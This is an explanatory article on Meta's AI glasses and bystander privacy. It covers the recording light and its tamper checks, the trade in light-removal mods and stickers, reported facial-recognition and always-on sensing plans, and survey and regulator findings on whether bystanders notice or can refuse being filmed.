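# Meta's AI glasses: the recording light, continuous sensing and facial recognition

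## Meta's AI glasses and the reports of July 2026

Meta's AI glasses look like ordinary glasses but have microphones, small speakers, an AI assistant and, in most models, a camera. Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops them with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. The wearer can take photos, record video, make calls or ask the assistant questions without reaching for a phone. A bystander is anyone else the camera or microphones may pick up. Most of the dispute over the glasses is about what bystanders can know about being picked up, and whether they can refuse.

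Two events in one week sharpened that dispute. On July 7, 2026, in *Meta's AI Glasses: Your Questions Answered*, Meta (2026) announced an update that disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has altered or destroyed the recording light. This is the white light on the front of the glasses that blinks during a photo or video. The same week, the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, the newspaper described prototypes that would collect sound continuously and take photos every few seconds, so the wearer could later ask the assistant about the day. Executives had discussed leaving the recording light off while the glasses collected this sound and these photos.

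Meta's post and the Financial Times story probably appeared no more than a day apart. PPC Land confirms July 7 as the date of Meta's post. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly testing prototype AI specs that record everything* (2026) cites the newspaper by name and is timestamped 10:34 p.m. Eastern time on July 8. Sarwar (2026), in *Meta could be working on always-seeing, always-hearing smart glasses*, was covering super-sensing before 5:30 a.m. Pacific time that day. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* places the newspaper's report two days after Meta's post, which would be July 9, too late to fit the earlier coverage.

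The timing invited suspicion. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at the firm Fox Rothschild, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a cynic could see the safety announcement as a distraction from the prototype. Meta knew the Financial Times story was coming, because it gave the newspaper a statement for it. But engineers seldom write and test an update of this kind in a few days. At most, the story affected when Meta published the post, and nobody has shown that it did.

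In February, the New York Times had already reported, from internal documents, that Meta was developing facial recognition for the glasses. On June 4, WIRED reported finding the code for such a feature, internally called NameTag, in the glasses' phone app. Meta removed nearly all of it the next day, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026).

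### The product line

The first model, Ray-Ban Stories, went on sale in 2021, and Ray-Ban Meta followed in 2023. Meta numbers these models inconsistently. Its short policy paper *Bystander Privacy* (2025) counts Ray-Ban Stories as the first generation and Ray-Ban Meta as the second, while its help pages call the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta "Gen 1". Meta states that covering the recording light disables the camera "beginning with our second generation". Someone with a "Gen 1" pair could easily conclude that it lacks this safeguard, although the pair is second-generation by the paper's count and therefore has it.

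The range has since grown beyond Ray-Ban's classic frames. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) cover the Oakley Meta HSTN, the sportier Oakley Meta Vanguard and the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen for the wearer and responds to hand gestures through a wristband. MacRumors' *Meta Launches Its Own $299 Smart Glasses Ahead of Apple's Debut* (2026) dates the launch of Meta Glasses, a line sold under Meta's own name, to June 23, 2026. They started at $299 and went on sale in 17 countries, 11 of them in the European Union.

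The number of pairs in use is uncertain. Meta claimed "millions of units" sold over five years in its June announcement and millions of daily users in its July post, but gave no exact figure for either. Tokenfeed, a small news site, reports seven million pairs sold in 2025 and a Meta target of ten million for the second half of 2026. The 2025 figure is consistent with Meta's wording, but a small news site is weak evidence for a precise number. It is safe to say that the glasses are a mass product, and that many people who have never bought a pair have been in front of someone wearing one.

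Meta added two models to the line on September 23, as reported in Schoon's *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs* (2026). The third-generation Ray-Ban Meta costs $449 and has a 12-megapixel camera and six microphones. The Ray-Ban Meta Audio costs $349, was due to ship on October 13 and has no camera. It plays music, takes calls and connects the wearer to the assistant, now called Muse. TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) interprets the missing camera as an attempt to sidestep the privacy complaints, although Meta's keynote did not draw attention to the omission. The audio model removes the concerns about covert filming and facial recognition but not those about sound, since its microphones also pick up bystanders' voices.

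### An ordinary photo, and a question to the assistant

Take a wearer at a birthday party who wants a picture of the cake. The wearer presses the capture button on the frame, or speaks the command "Hey Meta, take a photo." The recording light blinks and the glasses make a shutter sound, which the wearer can hear and people at a distance cannot. For a video, the wearer holds the button down to start and presses it again to stop, and the light keeps signalling throughout. (Meta's July post has the light blinking during a video; Meta's *How to capture photos and videos with AI glasses* has it staying on.)

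The picture is now on the glasses. To view or share it, the wearer must connect the glasses to the Meta AI app on a phone and import the file, which moves it to the phone's photo library. Up to this point, according to Meta, only the wearer can see it. If the wearer posts it to Instagram or sends it to the assistant, Meta treats it like anything else shared there.

A question to the assistant is handled differently. If the wearer looks at a vase and asks what the flowers are, the glasses send a photo to Meta's cloud, where an AI model processes it, and the answer comes back as speech, according to a Meta help page. The question, image and reply then appear in the app's chat history. The wearer may not think of this as taking a photo, but the image has left their devices, and it shows any guest who was standing behind the flowers.

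Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that contractors sometimes review media that wearers share with Meta AI, after it passes through a filter meant to remove identifying information. Earlier in 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that reviewers in Kenya had received footage of people having sex and using the bathroom, so the filter either missed such scenes or was not designed to catch them.

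Under the policy in Meta's 2025 paper, the recording light turns on when the wearer takes photos or videos to keep, or streams live. It stays off when the camera is used only for the assistant, so people in view get no signal. The 2023 Ray-Ban Meta is an exception because its hardware turns the light on whenever the camera is used.

Meta has also begun to let a single command start multiple captures. Since May 2026, members of its early-access programme in the United States and Canada have been able to start "autocapture" by voice, after which the assistant records moments by itself and edits them into highlight videos. According to *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026), a Meta patent document published on August 13 describes a system that would recognise who is in the frame, make a clip whenever one of those people did something, such as picking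 up an object, and assemble the clips into a reel of an event, for example a dinner party.

### Recording, recognition and consent

Much of the argument about the glasses goes wrong because people use one word, especially "recording", for two things. In the narrow sense, recording means producing a photo, video or sound file that someone can open later. Sensing is broader. It means taking in images or sound and extracting something from them, such as a translation or the location of someone's keys, whether or not any file is kept. Glasses that respond to "Hey Meta" must presumably process sound all the time to catch the phrase, but few people would call that recording. Meta's promises about the recording light apply to captures "for your gallery", which, as Biometric Update points out, is narrower than a promise about every use of the camera.

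The boundary between saving a picture and using an AI feature is also less clear than Meta's policy suggests. The 2025 paper contrasts pictures saved for later with AI features used "in the moment", where the wearer does not intend to save anything. But the image used to answer a question stays in the chat history, where the wearer can look at it again. Where the image is stored seems to make little difference to the person in it. Meta says it takes steps such as removing "key identifiable information" when the light is off, but the paper does not specify which information Meta removes or when.

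Face detection can be confused with facial recognition. Face detection determines whether and where an image contains a face, which phone cameras do in order to focus. Facial recognition determines whose face it is. A model converts the face into a list of numbers called a faceprint, and software compares it with a reference set of stored faceprints from people whose names are known. The software can name only people in that set. If the set contained only the wearer's friends and colleagues, the glasses would be a rather intrusive memory aid, but if it came from the public web, they could also name strangers.

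The July update makes the recording light a more dependable form of notice, but it does not give bystanders a way to consent. A working light tells a bystander who sees and understands it that the glasses are taking a photo or video. It gives them no chance to agree or refuse first, because the capture has already started when the light blinks. A wearer may accept that contractors can review what goes to Meta AI, but, as Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out, the people in the footage may never have agreed to anything.

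### What has shipped and what has not

Press coverage often does not distinguish between features that anyone can buy, code for a feature that Meta has not released, and plans known only from unnamed sources. The table sorts the main claims as they stood in early October 2026.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the light disables the camera | Shipped | Meta |
| Altering or destroying the light disables the camera | Update announced July 7, 2026 | Meta |
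| The light stays off when the camera serves the assistant | Shipped, except on the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta | Meta |
| The assistant chooses what to film after one command | Early access since May 2026 | Meta |
| The glasses recognise faces (NameTag) | Unreleased; code found in the app and mostly removed in June 2026 | WIRED, through The Next Web |
| The glasses sense continuously | Reported prototype; Meta does not comment on prototypes | Financial Times, through Quiroz-Gutierrez |
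| The light stays off during continuous sensing | Reported as under discussion | Financial Times, through Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| The glasses make highlight reels of recognised people | Patent document only | Cox |

Of the unreleased features, NameTag has the firmest evidence behind it, because its code was in an app that Meta had distributed to more than 50 million phones. (Some people install the app only to use the assistant, without the glasses.) Before the WIRED report, Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, declined to explain how the system would work, saying that "the feature does not exist". Four days after the report, he called it "purely exploratory" and said that Meta had made no final decision. Later in June, according to MacRumors, the company said that it had explored ways to identify people the wearer knows but did not have the feature in active development. The Next Web reported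 that Meta declined to tell WIRED whether the system would ever send biometric data to its servers. *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (Campbell, 2026) describes NameTag as unreleased, so Stone's denial is accurate if a feature is something customers can use, but misleading if it suggests that Meta had built nothing.

The evidence for super-sensing comes from news reports, since no outsider has examined the device. The technology publication The Information reported on a "supersensing" pair with always-on cameras before the Financial Times did, as Daring Fireball's *Meta Reportedly Has a Slew of New Smart Glasses Planned* (2026) noted in early June. The two newsrooms could share a source, but the project very probably exists, and Meta has not denied it. Its spokesperson, Dina El-Kassaby, instead pointed to Aria, Meta's research glasses, as an example of helping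 people "without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras work".

The claim about the light is weaker, and it was stated more firmly when it was repeated. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that executives had discussed leaving the light off and that the plans could still change, while SiliconANGLE wrote that they "aren't planning to activate" it. Quiroz-Gutierrez's more cautious wording is safer. Meta's public page on product testing states that an LED lights up on prototype glasses while their cameras are in use, but the passage concerns captures that a tester starts by voice or from a connected device, so it may not cover a prototype that takes photos by itself.

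The patent document is the weakest evidence of Meta's plans, because large companies patent many ideas they never build. By early October, there had been no reports that Meta had launched or cancelled super-sensing, and the camera glasses it released in September were an update of an existing model.

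## The recording light and how the glasses detect tampering

The recording light has no off switch, but Meta's promise that it will turn on covers only livestreams and photos and videos saved to the wearer's gallery. On newer models, it stays off when the assistant uses the camera, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it might also stay off during super-sensing. Tampering with the light therefore matters only when it would otherwise turn on, chiefly when the wearer is filming something to keep.

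The recording light on Ray-Ban Stories measured 0.9 millimetres. Meta enlarged it to 2 millimetres for the Ray-Ban Meta and added a blinking pattern. If those figures are diameters, the newer light has almost five times the area, but it is still only about as wide as the lead in a wooden pencil. Meta says it tested how bright the light must be to show in daylight and how fast it should blink, but it gave no results in its July post. People nearby may also fail to notice a light that is bright enough to see.

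In the same post, Meta said it relies on a light rather than the shutter sound because making the sound audible at a distance is "simply not practical" and because people already know such lights from laptops and older video cameras. Meta did not say why a louder sound would be impractical. One plausible reason is that a video would need a sound lasting as long as the recording, which the glasses' own microphones would pick up. Unlike a light, though, a sound reaches people who are facing the other way.

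### The checks from 2023 to September 2026

The recording light has no off switch, but a wearer could cover it with tape, so Meta built a tamper check into the Ray-Ban Meta in 2023. If the glasses detect that the light is blocked, the camera takes no photos or videos until the light is clear again. The 2021 Ray-Ban Stories did not have this check. The check seems to have stopped at least some crude attempts to cover the light. When a TikTok seller promoted vinyl stickers called "Ghost Dots" in August 2025, Android Authority (2025) judged from online comments that they did not work.

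The check detected only whether something was covering the light. If someone had destroyed the light, the camera kept working, according to Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update*. Techwalla's *Ray-Ban Meta Recording Light Removal*, a weak source, reports that IPVM, a publication that tests surveillance equipment, found the same flaw in version 25 of the glasses' software, more than 16 months after Meta had publicly committed to fixing it. That finding is consistent with the fix arriving in version 26.

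On July 7, Meta announced that its glasses would disable the camera if the recording light had been altered or destroyed. The change came in version 26, a mandatory update for the Ray-Ban Meta, the Oakley Meta models and the new Meta Glasses, and it also applies to pairs modified before the update. Owners of these pairs can still use the speakers and microphones and make calls. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Meta Glasses Users Are Getting Their Cameras Bricked After Tampering With LED* that destroying the light disables the camera permanently, while a wearer who has only covered the light can restore the camera by uncovering it.

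Road to VR also offers a simpler explanation for the timing of the July announcement than a wish to distract from the Financial Times story. Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, told The Verge that Meta had planned the update for after the release of the cheaper Meta Glasses, and that the company knew misuse was increasing as more people bought glasses. The announcement came two weeks after that release, which fits the plan.

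The next, more basic gap was that the glasses checked the light only when a recording began, so a wearer could start a video and then cover the light. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) compared this to the first PlayStation, which checked that a disc was genuine only at start-up, so owners could swap in a copy afterwards. On August 27, Himel announced an update that stops the recording if the wearer covers the light partway through.

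Meta's earlier wording had suggested that the glasses already did this. Its 2025 paper described a check that disables capture if something covers the light "when a user is actively capturing photos or videos". The summary at the top of its July 2026 post stated without qualification that covering the light disables the camera. Neither description was accurate for a video already being recorded.

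A check at the start of a capture establishes only that the light was clear at that moment. This is nearly enough for a photo, which is over almost at once, but with only this check the glasses would not detect a light covered partway through a ten-minute video. Kuo (2026), in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*, described the August change in programming terms: Meta turned a precondition, which must be true when a process begins, into an invariant, which must stay true until the process ends.

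The new check probably still allows brief filming with the light covered. Kuo assumes that the glasses test the light at intervals, since constant testing would drain the battery. If they tested it once a second and filmed at 30 frames a second, for example, a wearer could capture up to about 30 frames with the light covered before the camera stopped. Meta has not published the actual interval or, as Kuo noted, how the detection works, which software version contains the change, or whether all the models behave alike.

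Maxwell wrote that the August update was a response to a CBS reporter who had kept filming with the light covered. That report may have sped up the update, but Kuo found that tutorials were already circulating on Instagram, so Meta had probably known about the problem before the report.

The new information in early September was Meta's estimate of how many people had tampered with the light, though some coverage reads as if Meta had released another update. The penalty of permanently losing the camera, which Maxwell attributed to the "newest update", dates from July, as Engadget's *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature* shows. CBS News' *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others* (2026), published on September 2, covers the July and August changes together.

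### The trade in modified glasses

Before the July update, removing the light had become a small business. In October 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist with customers around the United States. In June 2026, the technology journalist Joanna Stern reported that people were advertising the service for up to $100 on Facebook Marketplace, which Meta runs. Some of the ads promised a "stealth mode", according to Social Media Today. Techwalla puts the price at $50 to $100, and both Techwalla and TechSpot report sellers in 30 states. A few dozen hobbyists could account for that spread, and there is no reliable count of the pairs they modified.

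Meta's terms of service already forbade wearers to tamper with the glasses or obscure the light. The company now also removes ads, posts and Marketplace listings for tampering services and may ban the accounts behind them. It says it takes legal action against sellers, on its platforms and elsewhere, although it named no case in its July post. A California bill would make some of this trade a crime.

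Meta told CBS News that these measures were having a "deterrent effect" and that companies offering to tamper with the light had shut down. Android Central's *Meta just closed another loophole that could let its smart glasses record* reports a similar statement about "several businesses". The claim is believable even without the companies' names, because since the July update a customer who pays $60 to remove the light risks ending up with glasses that cannot film at all.

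Accessories that hide the light without damaging it took their place. By the end of July, after the update had begun to roll out, Engadget's Karissa Bell had bought and tried several. One was a $16.99 kit of a dozen stickers. When Bell used them on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, some light was still visible up close or from an angle, but outdoors Bell could not see it at all, and the glasses never gave a warning. A cover made for the Oakley Meta Vanguard, sold at $15 for ten, hid the light completely. Bell found similar items on Amazon and dozens of videos promoting them. Meta replied that such products violate its policies and that it was "exploring ways to strengthen" its detection.

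### How many people have tampered with the light

*Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* (Capelouto, 2026) reported on September 1 that thousands of wearers had lost the use of their cameras. Capelouto estimated that number from sales figures and from Himel, who told him that wearers had tampered with less than 0.1% of all glasses sold. Sales came to seven million pairs in 2025, and 0.1% of that is 7,000. Including sales from other years would raise the figure, but the actual share could be well below 0.1%, so "thousands" is a fair estimate.

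It is also unclear what the share measures. Capelouto describes it as the share of glasses that people have tampered with, while Maxwell, citing Business Insider, describes it as the share on which Meta has taken action. The two would be equal only if Meta caught everyone who tampered, and Bell's stickers show that it did not. A count based on what the glasses detect would miss anyone who used the stickers successfully.

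Using "all glasses sold" as the total makes the share look even smaller, because it presumably includes Ray-Ban Stories, which have no tamper check, and pairs that nobody wears any more. The share could also be overstated if the glasses register a light broken in a fall as one destroyed on purpose. PPC Land noted that Meta has not disclosed how the glasses recognise a destroyed light, so outsiders cannot judge how often this happens.

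### Whether the protections are working

In the post announcing the August update, Himel also wrote that very few people try to get around the protections, and took the lengths to which those few must go as proof that "our efforts are working". This confuses how much money, trouble and risk it takes to film someone covertly with how often people do it. Making covert filming harder should make it less common, but evidence that it has become harder doesn't show that people do it less.

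Himel is only half right even about cost. The July update did make destroying the light far more expensive. It used to cost up to $100, and now the owner can also lose the camera in a pair of glasses that sells for $299 or more. But in late July a wearer could hide the light with a sticker for a couple of dollars, much less than sellers had been charging in June. A sticker leaves the glasses intact, and if it triggers the check, the wearer can take it off. Kuo made the same objection, calling a sticker "a considerably shorter length to go to" than removing a component.

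Bell's test covered only a handful of products and took place about a month before the August update. Himel described that update as changing when the glasses check the light, not what they can detect, so a sticker that went undetected at the start of a video would probably go undetected in the middle too. Meta may have improved the detection since then. The test is strong evidence against Himel's claim as of late July, but weaker evidence about the glasses on sale in the autumn.

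Meta has published almost nothing useful about the rate of abuse. A single percentage from a single date cannot show a trend. PPC Land noted that the July post did not give the number of tampering attempts Meta had detected since it introduced the first check, and Capelouto got no specific figures either. The most useful number would be monthly attempts per thousand glasses in use, before and after each update. Meta could probably produce something close to it, since it could estimate a share. Someone outside the company would also need to test the light-blocking products on sale and report how many the glasses fail to detect.

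Tampering can also become a bigger problem while its rate stays low. If one wearer in a thousand tampers with the light and the number of wearers doubles, the rate stays the same but twice as many people wear glasses with a hidden light. That number matters more to bystanders than the rate, and Himel had already acknowledged in July that misuse was growing along with sales.

The Next Web's *A $2 sticker defeats the one feature holding Meta’s ‘pervert glasses’ together* cites an investigation that found hundreds of harassment videos still online weeks after Meta had banned them. Maxwell relays a report that Meta has removed thousands of posts involving harassment, pranks and "pickup artists", people who film their attempts to chat up strangers. These figures show that the abuse is real and that Meta removes some of it, but not how many of the videos involved a hidden light, since a person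 can film a stranger for a prank with the light blinking normally.

Himel was more careful in speaking to Capelouto, calling the contest with tamperers "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and saying, "I don't think we'll ever be done". Events since 2025 support this. The check appeared to defeat the early stickers, people then paid to have the light destroyed, Meta disabled those cameras, and by the end of July there were stickers that worked.

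### The limits of a device that checks itself

This will probably continue, because the glasses have to check the light from inside the frame and use the result as a stand-in for whether a bystander several metres away can see it. The result is usually right, but the wearer has the glasses at home and as much time as they like to find a case where it is wrong. The bystander has no way to inspect the glasses, and from across a café table, a pair that is recording with its light well hidden looks the same as one that is not recording.

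Kuo concluded that Meta needs new hardware, not another software update, reasoning that the check runs on the same chip as the camera. Kuo gave no source for that detail, but the argument does not depend on it, because any check on the glasses runs on a device owned by the person it is supposed to restrain. The check can still stop someone acting on impulse, and the threat of losing the camera may deter someone who has planned ahead. But it cannot guarantee to bystanders that the camera is idle when the light is off.

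Better hardware helps against malicious software. The security specialist Bruce Schneier relays the standard reasoning in *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights*. If engineers wire the light to the camera so that one cannot run without the other, no program on the device can film with the light off, whatever permissions it has. The owner can still cover the light.

An Apple patent application, filed in January 2026 and made public on August 13, has the same strength and weakness. *Apple's Smart Glasses Recording Patent Puts a Microphone in Charge* (Kuo, 2026) explains that when a camera or microphone starts capturing, a dedicated audio processor, separate from the ordinary software, generates a sound. A protected microphone then listens for the sound over what Apple calls a "direct (e.g., untamperable) path", and a second secure processor confirms that the device played it as intended. An app that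 tried to suppress or fake the signal would fail because it could not reach these parts.

The sound is mainly for the device's user, though Apple leaves open using it to alert bystanders. Apple's stated concern is that a small device may have no room for a light, or no room where its user can see it. Glasses have the second problem, because their recording light faces away from the wearer. So Apple has not solved the problem that led Meta to reject a louder shutter sound.

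Kuo's two articles disagree about how much the design would achieve. On August 28, Kuo presented it as a check that does not depend on the wearer's good faith. On August 17, Kuo had noted that every safeguard in the application is aimed at software, and that the design would be worth "roughly nothing" against tape over the speaker. The earlier assessment is more accurate, though a little harsh. The microphone might detect that something is muffling the sound, but it sits in the frame, close to the speaker, and could pick up a sound that nobody else in the room can hear, in which case Apple would have the same difficulty with sound that Meta has with light.

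Apple has also worked on the problem Meta faces. AppleInsider's *Apple developing tamper-proof camera indicator for AR headset privacy* describes earlier applications for a recording light that bystanders could see and that would be harder to tamper with. In July 2026, Android Authority relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple's planned glasses would have a recording light and a camera block like Meta's. If Apple ever uses the verified sound in its glasses, it may well use it alongside the light.

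Meta's *Secure hardware-enforced sensor privacy systems and methods for performing thereon* (2026), a patent application published a week after Apple's, also moves these controls into hardware. It describes a physical switch that cuts off the camera and microphones through a circuit that software cannot override. In one version, a protected part of the chip also turns on the recording light when the wearer takes a photo, but leaves it off when the camera is mapping the surroundings, on the reasoning that those images never reach storage the wearer can open. Such a chip would stop a rogue app from filming without the light. The hardware would also enforce Meta's own view of which camera uses bystanders need to know about.

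## Whether the light warns the people being filmed

Even a recording light that works perfectly, on glasses nobody has tampered with, protects bystanders only if they can make use of it. In an email to Tech Policy Press about an encounter in India, a Meta spokesperson said that the light tells other people a recording is under way and that wearers are responsible for using the glasses safely. For the light to protect someone, four things must be true:

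1. The bystander sees the light.
2. The bystander knows that it means a photo or video.
3. The bystander learns of the recording early enough to do something about it.
4. The bystander can then refuse, and the refusal has some effect.

Each step depends on the one before, so modest losses compound. If each step worked for 80% of the people who reached it, the light would protect about 41% of those in view (0.8⁴). The 80% is an illustration, and the evidence suggests some of the real figures are lower.

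### Seeing the light

Two German authorities examined the light in 2026 and came to opposite conclusions. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, inspected several Ray-Ban Meta models at different distances and in different lighting. It concluded that a bystander up to five metres away could clearly tell that the wearer was recording them. Nicolaus (2026), in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*, reported that the agency refused to share its test records and had no plans to publish them.

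Hamburg's data-protection authority, which oversees Meta's services in Germany, published a report on September 10 based mainly on the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta. According to PPC Land, its investigators found that the light was essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and that it helped only people who stood close to the wearer and looked straight at the frame. They thought the light on the newer "Gen 2" model was somewhat better because it alternates between off and bright during a video, rather than between dim and bright as on the 2023 model.

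The two authorities could both be right about a person standing three metres away in a shaded room, but they disagree about bright light. Nobody outside the Bundesnetzagentur can work out why they disagree without its records. Hamburg's finding deserves more weight for now because it comes with a published account of the investigation.

Neither inspection tested whether people notice the light without being told to look for it. Inspectors know where the light is and wait for it to blink, while a bystander is usually talking to someone or looking at a phone. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025), a paper on warning distracted bystanders, cites earlier work by Koelle and colleagues, who found that status lights are often too subtle. Their participants strongly preferred a physical shutter that covers the lens. Failing to notice a closed shutter tends to be harmless, because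 it only makes people careful for no reason, but someone who misses a light will assume that nobody is filming.

The TU Wien study *Seeing the Recording* compares recording indicators on glasses by showing participants short videos of social situations. It may show which design people find clearest, but it will not show how many people would notice an indicator unprompted, because participants learn from the invitation that the study is about recording indicators.

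### Knowing what it means

In a survey by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of digital violence, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train*). If the true figure for the second step is 39%, the share who did recognise the light, the illustrative total above falls from 41% to 20%.

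HateAid also has a stake in the answer. Its *Big Brother is watching* (2026) announced a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers, and called for a ban on selling one Ray-Ban Meta model in Germany. Prosecutors have begun a preliminary review, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *German Advocacy Group Lodges Criminal Complaint Over Meta AI Glasses*. HateAid's stake does not make the survey wrong, but Soares gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions, and the wording matters a great deal here. People who see a still picture of a lit LED may do worse than people who see it blink on someone's face.

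Similarly, only 20% of adults in an American survey by Security.org were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses with cameras, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported. Some of them would presumably fail a test, since confidence is a poor measure of ability. Recognising the glasses matters because a person who takes them for ordinary frames could easily mistake a blink of white light for a reflection.

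The signal is also harder to learn because it varies by model and by how the camera is used. PPC Land's account of the Hamburg tests describes a flash of about one second for a photo on the 2023 model and a dim glow when the assistant uses the camera. Newer models give no signal when the assistant uses the camera, so a bystander who has learned what the blinking means may wrongly conclude that the camera is idle whenever the light is off.

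A public campaign by Meta could teach more people what the light means. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, favours public education and better product design over banning products. To test whether a campaign works, researchers could ask random samples of people what a blinking light on a pair of glasses means, before and after the campaign, in places with and without it. The question would have to be open-ended, because listing "recording" as an option would suggest the answer.

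Meta may not be able to convince most people that the light is sufficient just by explaining it. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in mainland China. They first showed everyone where the light is on the glasses and explained what it signals. Even then, only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered such lights sufficient. About four in ten in each group said the lights were too small and easy to overlook. More than a third of bystanders said the lights disappear in bright surroundings, and a similar share said the lights mean nothing to people who don't know the glasses.

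A campaign could address the last of these complaints but not the first two. Wang and colleagues also found that people more familiar with the glasses rated the light higher, though even current users rated it only around the middle of the scale. When asked what they would add, 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers chose a sound. The study measured opinions, not whether anyone noticed a light, and the researchers recruited the bystanders through university mailing lists, so the sample was unusually well educated.

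### Learning of it in time

For a photo, the third step nearly always fails, because the camera has already taken the picture by the time a bystander works out what the flash was. A video leaves more time, so someone who notices the light after five seconds can still turn away for the rest of the recording.

A woman waiting for a tram on a sunny street might not notice a man filming her for 20 seconds from the opposite pavement, eight metres away, even if his Ray-Ban Meta glasses are unmodified and the light blinks the whole time. If the light is 2 millimetres across, it covers slightly less than one arcminute of her view at that distance, about the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. She could see it only as a point, and only if it stood out against the sunlit street, which Hamburg's findings suggest it would not. She is also outside the five metres for which the Bundesnetzagentur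 vouched, and she is reading the timetable. If the man posts the clip that evening with a joke about her coat, she might not learn of it until a colleague sends her the link two days later.

The glasses worked as designed, and the tamper check had nothing to detect because nobody had tampered with the light. If the man had stood two metres away in the shade, she might have seen it. She would still have had to recognise what it meant, work out that he was filming her and not the tram stop, and speak to him, all within 20 seconds.

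Afterwards, she can report the clip to the platform or ask the man to delete it, but its removal depends on them. *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has said the company will take down content that harasses people. The joke might bring the clip under that policy, but without the joke the clip might well stay up, even though she would have had no more warning that she was being filmed.

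Techwalla's *Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* describes a similar case reported by the BBC. A stranger secretly filmed a woman identified as "Alice" through smart glasses. She found out when a friend sent her the video, which by then had more than 40,000 views. When she contacted the man who had posted it, he offered to remove it for a fee. HateAid says that victims of covert filming often find out only years later.

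### Notice, consent and the power to object

Notice means bystanders know someone is recording them. Consent means they agreed to it beforehand. The power to object means they can stop the recording or have it deleted. A sign under a shop's security camera gives customers notice, but they cannot have the camera switched off and can only avoid it by leaving. The recording light gives bystanders about the same notice and no more control, but walking away may not end the recording, because the wearer can follow them.

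Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that bystanders who want to opt out must know they are being recorded, then approach the wearer and ask for the recording to be deleted. Wang and colleagues asked bystanders how they would react to a wearer recording in six situations, including a street, a gym and a hospital. Depending on the situation, 52% to 80% said they would avoid the camera, but only 26% to 51% would ask the wearer to stop and 31% to 39% would ask for deletion. At work, 35% would put up with the recording, compared with 10% to 15% in the other situations, presumably because it is harder to confront a colleague or manager than a stranger. These are stated intentions, and fewer people would probably confront a wearer in practice.

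The request may also surprise the wearer. In the same survey, wearers rated the reasonableness of recording in a gym full of strangers at 4.17 out of 7, slightly above neutral. Bystanders there wanted to be asked for consent first noticeably more than wearers were willing to ask.

Public opinion surveys suggest that better notice would not satisfy most people. Bitkom commissioned a representative telephone survey of 1,164 people in Germany aged 16 and over, carried out between mid-May and mid-June 2026. In it, 82% thought it important that the glasses clearly show when they are recording, and 76% did not want others to record them with such glasses at all. At least 58% must have given both answers. For most respondents, then, a clear signal was no substitute for being left alone. (The same survey found that 43% had used smart glasses or would like to, so this was not a sample of people who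 hate the technology.)

The French data-protection regulator, CNIL, considers the recording light insufficient because of its limited range. It advises wearers to tell people nearby that they are using the glasses and to get everyone's consent before posting footage of them. In CNIL's online survey of 2,128 adults, conducted from January 22 to 29, 2026, 67% of respondents saw the glasses as a risk to privacy (*Smart glasses*, 2026), but that figure does not measure whether people notice the light.

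The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) on October 13. The statement points out that people may object even when they recognise the glasses, because the mere possibility of filming makes them uncomfortable, and that they may behave differently as a result. A recording light cannot help with this, because the discomfort begins while the light is off.

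On the same day, the EDPB published *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), a study it had commissioned at CNIL's suggestion. The study does not represent the EDPB's official position. Bruna, a sociologist, interviewed users and non-users of the glasses and found that the glasses are becoming a tool for people to watch one another and gather evidence in everyday disputes, and that they give the observer power over the observed. Interviews can show how people reason about the glasses, but they cannot establish how many people think that way or notice the light.

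Some researchers have tried to build consent into the device, so that bystanders do not have to notice anything. *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2026) describes a prototype, SITARA, that blurs faces at the moment of capture and restores them only if those people agree. Such a system would have blurred the face of the woman at the tram stop, but not necessarily her coat, and a colleague might have recognised her by that. The prototype runs on hardware based on the Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, so it is still some way from being a commercial pair of glasses.

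### Documented covert filming

Some wearers film people covertly. In March 2026, as Sataua recounts, WIRED reported that pickup artists and aspiring influencers were using Meta's glasses to record their approaches to women and posting the footage, often without the women realising they were being filmed. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) analysed 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026 and described a shift towards discreet filming from the wearer's point of view, which bystanders find hard to detect.

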